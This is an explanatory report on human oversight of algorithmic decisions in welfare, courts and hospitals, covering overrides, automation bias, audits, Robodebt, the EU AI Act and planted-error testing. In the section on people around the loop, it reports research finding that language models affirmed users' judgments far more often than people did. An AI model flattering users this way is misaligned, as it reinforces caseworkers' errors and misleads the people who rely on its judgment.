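Someone in that position can get the result she thinks is right without overriding anything. Suppose a caseworker at the invented benefits agency knows the system will misread a claimant's back pay. If she enters it under "other payments" instead of "income", the claim might score 40 instead of 82, and the agency would then pay it automatically. The claimant gets the right result, but the statistics count the case as one where the system needed no correction, so the managers have no reason to fix the rule. A caseworker could use the same trick to help an ineligible friend.

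Staff do not always have to work around a tool. Saxena and Guha describe a simple tool that organised caseworkers' decisions around how trauma affects a family. It led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

### Does extra information explain good overrides?

These studies suggest that overrides help when a professional has relevant information that the system lacks and the workflow lets her use it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two similar reasons for letting a person override an algorithm: the data may contain errors, or the case may have unusual features that make the algorithm unreliable.

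The table compares four of the settings. In all of them, professionals had authority to depart from the score, although the Allegheny workers sometimes needed a supervisor's approval.

| Setting | Override rate | Information outside the score | Did human judgment improve on the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | 34% of mandatory marks | The call, and correct records where the tool read zeros | Probably, especially when scores were too low |
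| Colorado child protection teams | None, because the tool gave a score without a recommendation | The new allegation and recent changes in the family | Probably |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | 18% of recommendations | Notes on mental health, housing and threats | For about 10% of judges |
| Sentencing in Virginia | More than half of recommendations for diversion | Culpability, which the score did not measure | No clear fall in reoffending, but fewer young people incarcerated |

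The two child welfare studies fit the explanation well. In Allegheny, some of the useful information was data that the system was supposed to have but had read incorrectly, so "information the system lacks" has to include the correct version of that data.

The bail study shows that access to more information does not ensure better decisions. All 62 judges received reports containing facts that the algorithm ignored and were free to act on them, but most would have done better if they had never overridden the algorithm. Besides having the additional facts, a professional must be able to tell which ones matter. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes research in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately modeled British judges' bail decisions, and a judge who relies on so few cues gains little from additional information.

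Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences between patients usually did not justify the departure, although such a study can miss differences that only the doctor could see.

Child protection teams may have been better than judges at separating useful facts from distracting ones because the teams discussed each case. A colleague can ask why an address matters before it affects the decision, whereas the bail judges usually decided alone from a report. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. But they did not assign teams at random, and the two settings differ in many other ways, so this explanation is less certain than the tool's overall benefit.

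Authority to act on information also matters. The Arkansas nurses could not add an hour of care, which shows how a workflow can make professionals' knowledge useless. Their case does not show how many good decisions they would have made with more authority, and none of the field studies randomly varied how much authority professionals had.

A 2023 study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and others tested the effect of information more directly. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more likely to decide correctly on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient. A hospital that shows a radiologist only the scan and the algorithm's prediction may therefore be withholding what she needs to improve on that prediction.

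## The case for moving oversight from cases to institutions

About 90% of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they could override, and the court had no reliable way to identify the other 10%. An organisation in that position might do better to work on the algorithm and the rules for using it than to rely on the people who check its outputs. Green had argued for this shift in 2022, drawing on a survey of government policies and the experiments then available.

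### What 41 policies ask of a person

Green collected 41 documents that set official rules or give official advice on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are guidance, and ten are about disputed American risk tools used in criminal justice or in Allegheny County's child welfare system.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Kenya and Argentina prohibit such decisions by default, as the GDPR does, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected. Of the 19 policies that Green compares on this point, 12 explicitly let a person ask for human review afterwards.

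Another 14 documents stress discretion. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for American courts, advised organisations to encourage staff to override the score where appropriate.

The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

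Green found the documents by following recent legislation, academic articles and news stories, so the survey is better evidence of which approaches exist than of how common they are. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the disputed risk tools, and several of their authors were defending a tool they had built or bought.

### Why Green thinks these policies fail

Green first objects that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not affect most of the disputed systems, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare agencies. Where the restriction applies, an agency can avoid it by adding a token reviewer. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision has already harmed them.

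Giving people discretion does not solve the problem if they use it badly. Green cites research on London police officers who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The conditions for meaningful involvement also do little to solve it. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have the authority to disagree, explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

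A score can also change what a decision-maker thinks about. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge might therefore think more about reoffending, and less about the defendant's children, than she would have without the score, even if she rejects the recommendation and her override looks like independent judgment in the court's statistics.

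The second objection is that promising human review makes bad systems easier to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. In a close case, the score could change the sentence even if, as the court could reply, it is only one consideration among several.

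Relying on a reviewer also shifts blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After a wrong facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If that figure is right, about four in every 100 matches would be correct. An officer who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones would still accept about ten wrong matches and four right ones. Green holds the leaders who chose such a system more responsible than the officers who used it.

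Some objections would remain even with better reviewers. Many critics of facial recognition object to the surveillance it makes possible, which would be at least as troubling if the system never made a mistake.

### Justify the system, then ask the public

Green proposes that an agency should have to write a report justifying an algorithm, and then get approval for it from the public or a democratically accountable body, before using it in high-stakes decisions.

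The report must show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, whether an algorithm belongs depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
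| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, perhaps under light supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

At the benefits agency, adding up a claimant's wages needs little discretion, so a well-tested system could do it. Deciding whether the cost of a funeral counts as hardship needs a lot, so Green would leave that to a caseworker unless research showed that the system helped her. Green would therefore keep people in many decisions, but would not count their presence as a safeguard until the agency had evidence that their oversight worked.

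The agency or its developer would get that evidence by first running quick experiments with laypeople and then testing practitioners in a laboratory. If the system passed, the agency would continue to monitor how staff used it, for example by checking whether overrides differed by race. Green thinks the default assumption should be that human oversight does not work, so the agency would bear the burden of proof.

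For the approval stage, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must publish a report on it, which the City Council discusses in public before approving or rejecting the plan. State and federal agencies could adapt the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule takes them into account.

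### How the argument has held up

Evidence published since 2022 supports Green's doubts about reviewers who have little information the system lacks. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment would have done better to ignore the AI once it had failed completely, and most of the bail judges would have done better if they had never overridden the system. The main counterexample is the child protection teams in Colorado. Children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could see the risk score, and the teams did not simply follow it.

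The Colorado trial weakens Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. A county that had to justify the same tool could cite a measured benefit for children instead of only promising that social workers would remain in charge.

The proposed sequence of tests has held up less well. In the Dutch experiments on predictions about teachers, members of the public followed advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, but civil servants did not. A preliminary test on laypeople might therefore mislead an agency about whether an arrangement would work with its own staff. Green also thought it promising to have reviewers answer before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, but this improved accuracy little or not at all in the Milan and heart-sound experiments.

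Good evidence can also take a long time to collect. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled more than 100,000 women and published its final results three years after the last of them joined. Few county agencies could run anything similar, and a developer might replace the software before the results arrived. If regulators demanded trials like this for every system, they would in effect prohibit most systems, including some that would help.

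Public approval has had mixed results too. In Arkansas, a judge stopped the home care formula because the state had not given proper notice of it, and a panel of legislators later backed rules that authorised it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission cut back its tool after hostile public comments, and judges ignored the reduced version. Approval makes leaders answerable for a system, which was part of Green's aim, but voters and legislators may know no better than the agency whether its rules are sound. They may also care little about a rule that affects only a few thousand disabled people.

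### Checking the people who check

Oversight by institutions still depends on people, who can be wrong or have reasons to ignore problems. Democracies have long dealt with this problem in government. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka describes a paradox in which citizens can trust a democracy because it builds distrust into its institutions. Democracies have elections, independent courts and separate powers because officials may fail or abuse their positions.

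Applied to AI, this "institutionalised distrust" means assuming that anyone who oversees a system, whether a caseworker or an auditor, may lack the necessary skill or have an incentive to do the job badly. An organisation should therefore have to show that its overseers are competent, limit how long an auditor serves, divide power between several bodies, publish how well oversight performs, and let people complain or sue when it fails.

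Suppose the benefits agency hires an outside firm to audit its scoring system. If the firm wants the contract renewed next year, it has an incentive to write a lenient report. The agency could reduce that incentive by changing auditors every three years, but each new firm would need months to learn how the system works. Measures that guard against bad motives can make it harder to keep people who are good at the work.

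If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Two such reviewers will disagree in 32% of cases and have no majority, but their disagreement shows that the case needs another look. These gains shrink if all the reviewers first see the same wrong recommendation, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

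### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include many that affect people's access to jobs, education and essential services. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the deployer assigns to this must be able to:

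- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate. A police force like Detroit's might therefore still need only one officer to confirm a match.

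The deployer has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules let the reviewer intervene but do not guarantee the right result in a given case. Suppose a well-trained caseworker who can reverse any refusal with one click approves a wrongful refusal without reading the payslips. The claimant may win an appeal under benefits law, but the mistake alone would not show that the provider or the agency had breached its duty to make oversight possible.

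The agency can also meet the formal conditions and still leave her too little time. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. A claimant could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but the article sets no minimum. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to address causes of automation bias in a system's design and context. A target of 25 claims a day is part of that context, and the provider does not control it.

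Article 26 comes closer to institutional oversight when it requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties match the two parts of the test for institutional oversight, detecting a fault and being able to stop it. But the article does not specify how many claims the agency should audit or how it should look for errors.

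Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using an AI system. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, the assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs.

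Much of this resembles the report in Green's first stage. But a deployer only has to describe its human oversight arrangements, whereas Green would require evidence that they work. The deployer also does not need the public's approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies and allows stricter scrutiny before they deploy a system, so national authorities may be able to demand more.

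None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the new dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

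Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Without the remaining standards, providers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight means.

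In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) dismisses the amendments as mostly cosmetic and accuses the EU of only buying time. The postponement leaves Article 14's requirements for human oversight much as they were, so it satisfies neither Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, nor Green, whose argument implies that it demands too little evidence.

### What an audit can miss

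An institution that relies less on individual review needs another way to find errors, and the usual one is to examine a random sample of past decisions. If a fault affects a share *p* of all cases, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains none of them is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the total number of cases. The table shows how quickly audits become unreliable as faults become rarer.

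| Share of cases with the fault | Chance of missing it with 100 cases | With 300 cases | With 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case, an auditor needs a sample of roughly 3/*p* cases, where *p* is the share of all cases that have the fault. That means 300 cases for a fault that affects one person in 100, and 3,000 for one that affects one in 1,000. If an audit of 300 claims finds nothing wrong, about 1% of all claims could still be faulty, or 100 claims at an agency that handles 10,000.

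The auditor also has to recognise the fault when she sees it. If she recognises it only half the time, the chance that an audit of 300 cases misses a fault affecting 1% of cases rises from 5% to 22%. Auditors usually have more time than caseworkers, but they can be just as inclined to accept a plausible output.

Targeting the sample can help a great deal. Suppose that 5% of claimants have irregular work, and the system misjudges one in ten of them. The fault affects 0.5% of all claims, and a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of missing it. If the auditors instead draw 60 claims from people with irregular work, the chance falls to 0.2%. But they would have to suspect that group first, perhaps because a caseworker had mentioned it.

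Even a successful audit mainly produces an estimate. Suppose the agency examines 300 of its 10,000 claims and finds that 12 were wrong. It can infer an error rate of about 4%, plausibly between 2% and 7%. If it corrects those 12 decisions, about 388 other people will still have the wrong result. The ICO's draft guidance makes the same point about spot checks, which do not add human involvement to the decisions nobody checked.

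An agency can do much more if the audit reveals a common cause. Once it knows that the system misreads back pay, it can search its records for every claimant who received a lump sum and reopen their files. A caseworker would have to find those people one at a time. An institution has more trouble with errors that have no common cause, such as those arising from an illegible digit on a scanned payslip or a family arrangement that no other claimant has.

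### What a rule leaves out

Those unusual cases are the basis of the main philosophical reply to Green. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones.

An institution can keep improving its rules, but it has to write them before it knows every case they will apply to. Suppose a claimant's savings exceed the limit for housing support because her neighbours collected money to bury her son. The agency could add an exemption for funeral collections. The next month, a man might exceed the limit because he is holding money for a sister in hospital, and the new exemption would not cover him. Someone has to be able to see that his case resembles hers in the way that matters, even though the records describe it differently.

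Green accepts much of this, citing Binns's argument that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgment. Green would let people make the decisions that need the most discretion. They differ more over decisions that are usually routine but occasionally aren't. Checking savings against a limit seems to need very little discretion until the woman with the funeral money applies. If the agency has automated that decision because most cases are simple, perhaps nobody will notice that hers needs judgment.

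Binns acknowledges that human judgment also creates a fairness problem, because it can conflict with consistency and people may receive unequal amounts of it. At the employer that received 500 applications, a recruiter might excuse a long gap in one candidate's career because he had been caring for his father. Another candidate with the same history might be among the 400 whom the software rejected. Only the first candidate would receive individual justice, and he would receive it because of a score unrelated to which of them needed it more.

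Giving everyone a right to a human decision would remove that inequality. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that European law had embraced the idea and American law was moving that way, but that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Green, citing Huq, doubts whether a general right is advisable. Such a right would also be hard to provide. If the two caseworkers at the benefits agency had to decide all 10,000 claims, they would have less than two minutes for each.

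A right to contest a decision uses reviewers' time more selectively. The claimant with the funeral money knows why her savings are unusual, so she can ask for a person when the standard process fails her. An audit cannot protect her in the same way because it will probably not include her claim. Green is right that many people never appeal and that help may come too late for those who do. Appeals should therefore not be the only protection, but without one it is unclear who would learn about the funeral.

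The AI Act will give such people some help. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* sets out a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, and its wording does not require the decision to be solely automated. It could therefore help someone like the Uber driver who lost his claim to information because an employee had interviewed him. The explanation would show him what to dispute, but it would not by itself entitle him to a different decision.

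### People around the loop

Framing oversight as a choice between the case and the institution can also leave out the relationships between people. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop and maintain the ability to oversee a system by working with others, rather than possessing it individually. Banks considers relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people affected by their decisions.

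A caseworker who is unsure about an unusual payment might ask a colleague. If a system shows her a precise score, she may feel no need to ask, and both lose a chance to learn. Chatbots could make this worse by agreeing with her. Banks cites research in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. That research did not test officials deciding cases, so it suggests a risk for the benefits agency but does not measure it.

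Developers need these contacts as well. Banks argues that they should study how professionals work together instead of only interviewing individual experts. A developer who spent a week at the benefits agency might notice that caseworkers always call the employer about lump sums, and learn from this that the payroll data was unreliable. By contrast, the hotline workers in Allegheny County had to guess how their tool behaved.

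Banks offers a theory but does not test it. Equity improved more among Colorado's bigger teams, which gives the theory some support, but discussion can also spread a mistake if everyone defers to a confident colleague. The theory is most useful as a warning about what audits measure, because an agency could pass an audit of its software, training and staffing even if its caseworkers never spoke to one another.

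### Robodebt and the warnings

Robodebt, the Australian debt recovery scheme, shows what can happen when an institution weakens individual checks and then ignores evidence that its rule is wrong. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The scheme often spread that income evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as evidence of what the person had earned in each one.

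Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. She would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, and the government could demand repayment of benefits she had been entitled to.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for records. The scheme left much of this work to the people who received the notices, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, too many for officials to investigate as they had before.

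A better audit would not have solved the problem, because officials already had reason to know about it. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal to the cabinet omitted that warning. Green's first stage would have required a written justification, but the same department would have written it and could have left out the legal advice again. Publication might have helped, since outside lawyers could have spotted the flaw.

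Individual challenges then exposed the fault repeatedly. From 2017, members of the welfare appeals tribunal overturned debts because an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme to comply with them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

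The tribunal had therefore provided effective oversight in the cases of people who appealed. But the department treated each ruling as settling only one person's dispute, and kept sending notices based on the same calculation for more than two years.

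## Ways to make objections in single cases count

To avoid repeating Robodebt, an institution has to give reviewers a fair chance to object and pass their objections to someone who can change the rule. It also has to find out when reviewers should have objected but didn't.

Regulators and researchers have proposed many ways to make objections in single cases count. Few working institutions have tested them, so most of the evidence comes from small studies or from neighbouring fields such as hospital alerts.

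### Time to review and freedom to disagree

The simplest protection is a limit on the number of cases a manager may assign. Suppose a careful review at the benefits agency takes 30 minutes. The two caseworkers have 18,000 minutes a month, so they can review 600 of the 1,000 proposed refusals. The agency has to hire more staff, send fewer claims to review or let some claimants wait. With a limit, managers have to make this choice openly instead of leaving each caseworker to decide which files to skim.

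The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, and the ICO asks for "a manageable caseload" in *Human review*, its guidance for organisations that use AI, but neither gives a number. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. But participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked and still followed wrong advice, so extra time probably helps only reviewers who have something useful to do with it.

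Reviewers must also be able to override the system without fearing punishment, but even that may not be enough if they know what their employer wants. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Those given the fair recommendations were no more likely to follow them than those given the unfair ones, and the professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An agency that protects review time but praises staff for keeping payments down should expect similar results.

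Accepting and rejecting an output should also take equal effort. At the Home Office, officials must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The benefits agency could instead ask every caseworker to enter the claimant's income, and the document that shows it, before the "accept" and "reject" buttons appear. At one minute per case, this would take about 17 hours a month, or 6% of the caseworkers' time. The case for equal effort rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A caseworker in a hurry could still copy the system's figure.

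A small study suggests a different design. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-grading every answer, and found this inefficient and frustrating. When the participants designed their own screens on paper, two of the four groups left out the decision to accept or reject each test, so that they would stop re-grading and look for the tests that needed attention.

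That makes sense if the overseer's job is to find weak spots in the grading. In a benefits office, refusals would go out unless someone objected, and nobody could tell a refusal that a caseworker had checked from one she never opened. This would also be hard to reconcile with the ICO's draft rule that a person must review each decision.

Faas and colleagues combined the workshops with a theory of what makes work satisfying to produce 12 points for designers to consider. Participants wanted to know what their corrections had achieved, for example how many students had passed because of them, and to discuss odd answers with colleagues. A caseworker who hears that her note got the rule changed has a reason to write another. But the groups only drew their designs, so the study can't show whether such features help people catch more errors.

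### A second reviewer

When a caseworker and the system disagree, a second caseworker can decide which is right. The EDPS describes two ways to apply this "four-eyes" principle. In sequence, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel, both people assess the case without knowing each other's answer, so neither influences the other.

If the two caseworkers override 20 recommendations a month, a second reading of each takes six hours in total. But if only overrides go to a colleague, overriding a recommendation becomes slower than accepting it and draws more scrutiny. The agency could also send 20 accepted recommendations and hide the first caseworker's answer from the colleague, so that a second reading doesn't imply the caseworker caused trouble. This doubles the time to 12 hours.

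A second reader also shows whether the first was right to object. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which generative AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where they differed, the human had made the mistake. A hospital that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have greatly overestimated the AI's error rate.

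Two reviewers may also each rely on the other to catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for oversight and applies it on paper to four fields, including hiring. In the hiring case, it identifies a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose a caseworker alone catches half of the errors. If two caseworkers each relax and catch only 30%, together they catch 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), so the agency pays for two reviews but catches almost no more errors than with one.

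### Two offices with the same override rate

According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, the domestic violence tool, in 95% of cases. That figure can't show whether the officers would have noticed a bad recommendation. An institution can test this by deliberately planting errors in the recommendations, because whoever plants them knows the right answer.

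Suppose the agency has a northern and a southern office that use the same system. Each reviews 1,000 real recommendations and overrides 20 of them, or 2%. The agency also slips 50 invented claims with wrong recommendations into each office's queue. The northern office catches 40 of them and the southern office catches five.

A senior caseworker then re-reads the 20 real overrides from each office. She finds that 16 of the northern ones were correct, but only two of the southern ones. If reviewers catch real errors about as often as planted ones, the agency can estimate the number of real errors by dividing the number of correct overrides by the share of planted errors caught.

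| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations overridden | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Overrides that were right | 16 | 2 |
| Estimated real errors before review | 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 | 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 18 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 4 | 18 |
| Errors after review | 8 | 36 |

Review reduced the northern office's errors from 20 to eight and raised the southern office's from 20 to 36, although the override rates were identical. The difference in catch rates is far too large to be due to chance. The estimate of 20 errors in the southern office is much less certain. Reviewers there caught five of 50, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, and two correct overrides could mean between about nine and 46 real errors.

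Checking the real overrides matters because an office could catch all 50 planted errors by rejecting everything. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the agency will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors.

Airports already use this method. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she found or missed them. The EDPS recommends it as a way to keep people alert when real failures are rare, but gives no figures for how well it works. The ICO's guidance suggests a more unusual exercise, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, presumably to test whether she keeps to her own reading of the evidence.

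Each office spends 15 hours reviewing 50 invented claims, at 18 minutes per claim, and someone has to write them convincingly and make sure that nobody acts on them. With 20 real errors and 50 planted ones among 1,050 claims, errors also become more than three times as common, which may make reviewers more alert than in an ordinary month. This would help claimants, but the test would overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors.

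Staff may reasonably see such tests as surveillance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for signs of fading attention, such as falling review times while approval rates stay the same. They warn that managers could reuse these data to judge staff performance, and that any such measure loses value once it becomes a target. If the agency required ten minutes for each file, a caseworker could leave the file open for that long without reading it.

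Planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and only among claims that reach a caseworker. Random review of cases that nobody flagged covers the rest, including the claims that the agency pays automatically. But it is a slow way to compare reviewers. If auditors re-read 100 accepted recommendations from each office, they should expect to find about two missed errors in the southern office and fewer than one in the northern. This takes twice as long as reviewing 50 planted errors and gives much less information about the difference between the offices.

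The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the system is uncertain or the risk is high, and making sure the sample represents different groups of people.

### From a recorded reason to a faulty rule

Suppose that half of the 20 real errors in each office occur because the payroll data still lists a job the claimant has left. On average, the northern caseworkers catch eight of these ten errors and write "job ended" or something similar each time. The southern caseworkers catch one, which looks like an isolated mistake.

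Eight similar notes among 20 overrides may point to a problem, but managers need to compare that number with what chance would produce. Even if overrides were spread at random over ten possible reasons, at least one reason would almost always appear three or more times. A better comparison is how common the feature is among all the files. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 claimants in each office recently left a job. If this had nothing to do with the overrides, fewer than one of the 20 overridden claims should involve it on average.

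The managers can now reopen the other claims from people who recently left a job, 22 in the northern office and 29 in the southern. This takes about 15 hours and finds the 11 people whose wrongful refusals the caseworkers missed. Nine of them had claimed at the southern office, so the northern caseworkers' objections helped people whose files they never saw. If each office had kept its own records, those nine would probably still have the wrong decision.

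The ICO's guidance tells organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, but real records are often poor. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden medication alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff had selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and the most common choice for the rest was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. Staff typed their own reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

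An override may not be an objection. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. For 650 of those overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were postponing a decision and may have thought the alert was correct. A hospital that treated all 742 overrides as complaints about the rule could remove a useful warning.

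Other overrides do result from a badly designed rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list, instead of the diagnosis for which the patient had been admitted. Another alert, which asked doctors to verify a patient's medicines, appeared if they opened the task before the pharmacists had done their part.

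Leaving such rules in place wastes time and can also make people less careful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. These alerts interrupt clinicians rather than decide what a person is entitled to, but a caseworker who has corrected the same fault 50 times could well stop reading carefully too.

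The agency can improve its records by giving caseworkers a short list of fixable problems to choose from, such as "payroll data out of date", and a box for anything else. It can also add successful appeals to the same log, since claimants know about errors that leave no trace in the file. People who never complain will still be missing from the log. The EDPS recommends collecting feedback from people affected by decisions and telling them what changed as a result. Before changing the rule, someone still has to check that a cluster of similar objections reflects a fault in the system and not a misunderstanding that several caseworkers share.

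### Someone who can change the rule

A log is of little use if nobody with authority has to read it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and redesign the system or the work around it, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. Anyone who finds a risk they can't deal with on their own should be able to pass it to another layer.

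Their example is a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist notices a wrong result and changes the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks at the pattern of errors across many patients, and a governance committee restricts the AI to certain groups. The clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions and report the problem to its supplier. The radiologist needs to know who has the power to redesign the software, though she doesn't need that power herself.

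The ICO adds that reviewers should be able to influence senior decisions, and that job descriptions and reporting lines should reflect this. The benefits agency could name one manager who must answer every report of a suspected fault within ten working days, and let staff take the report to someone else if she doesn't. This takes management time, and some reports will be mistaken. It also creates a record of who knew about a fault and when, which managers may not welcome. Gaube and colleagues tested their framework by filling in a template for each field, so there is no evidence yet that organisations using it correct faults sooner.

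Some faults need action before the agency can write a new rule. If the only options are to run the system or switch it off, managers will be reluctant to stop it, because two caseworkers can't handle 10,000 claims. A narrow pause is easier to use. The agency could stop automated recommendations only for people who recently left a job, and have caseworkers decide those 30 claims in each office from the documents.

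An organisation can pause an automated system only if it has another way to do the work. The ICO suggests that organisations prepare a fallback and agree how long they can use it while developers fix the system. Without a fallback, applications pile up, as they did in Arkansas after a court barred the home care formula. Staff also need to practise the manual process occasionally so that it works when needed.

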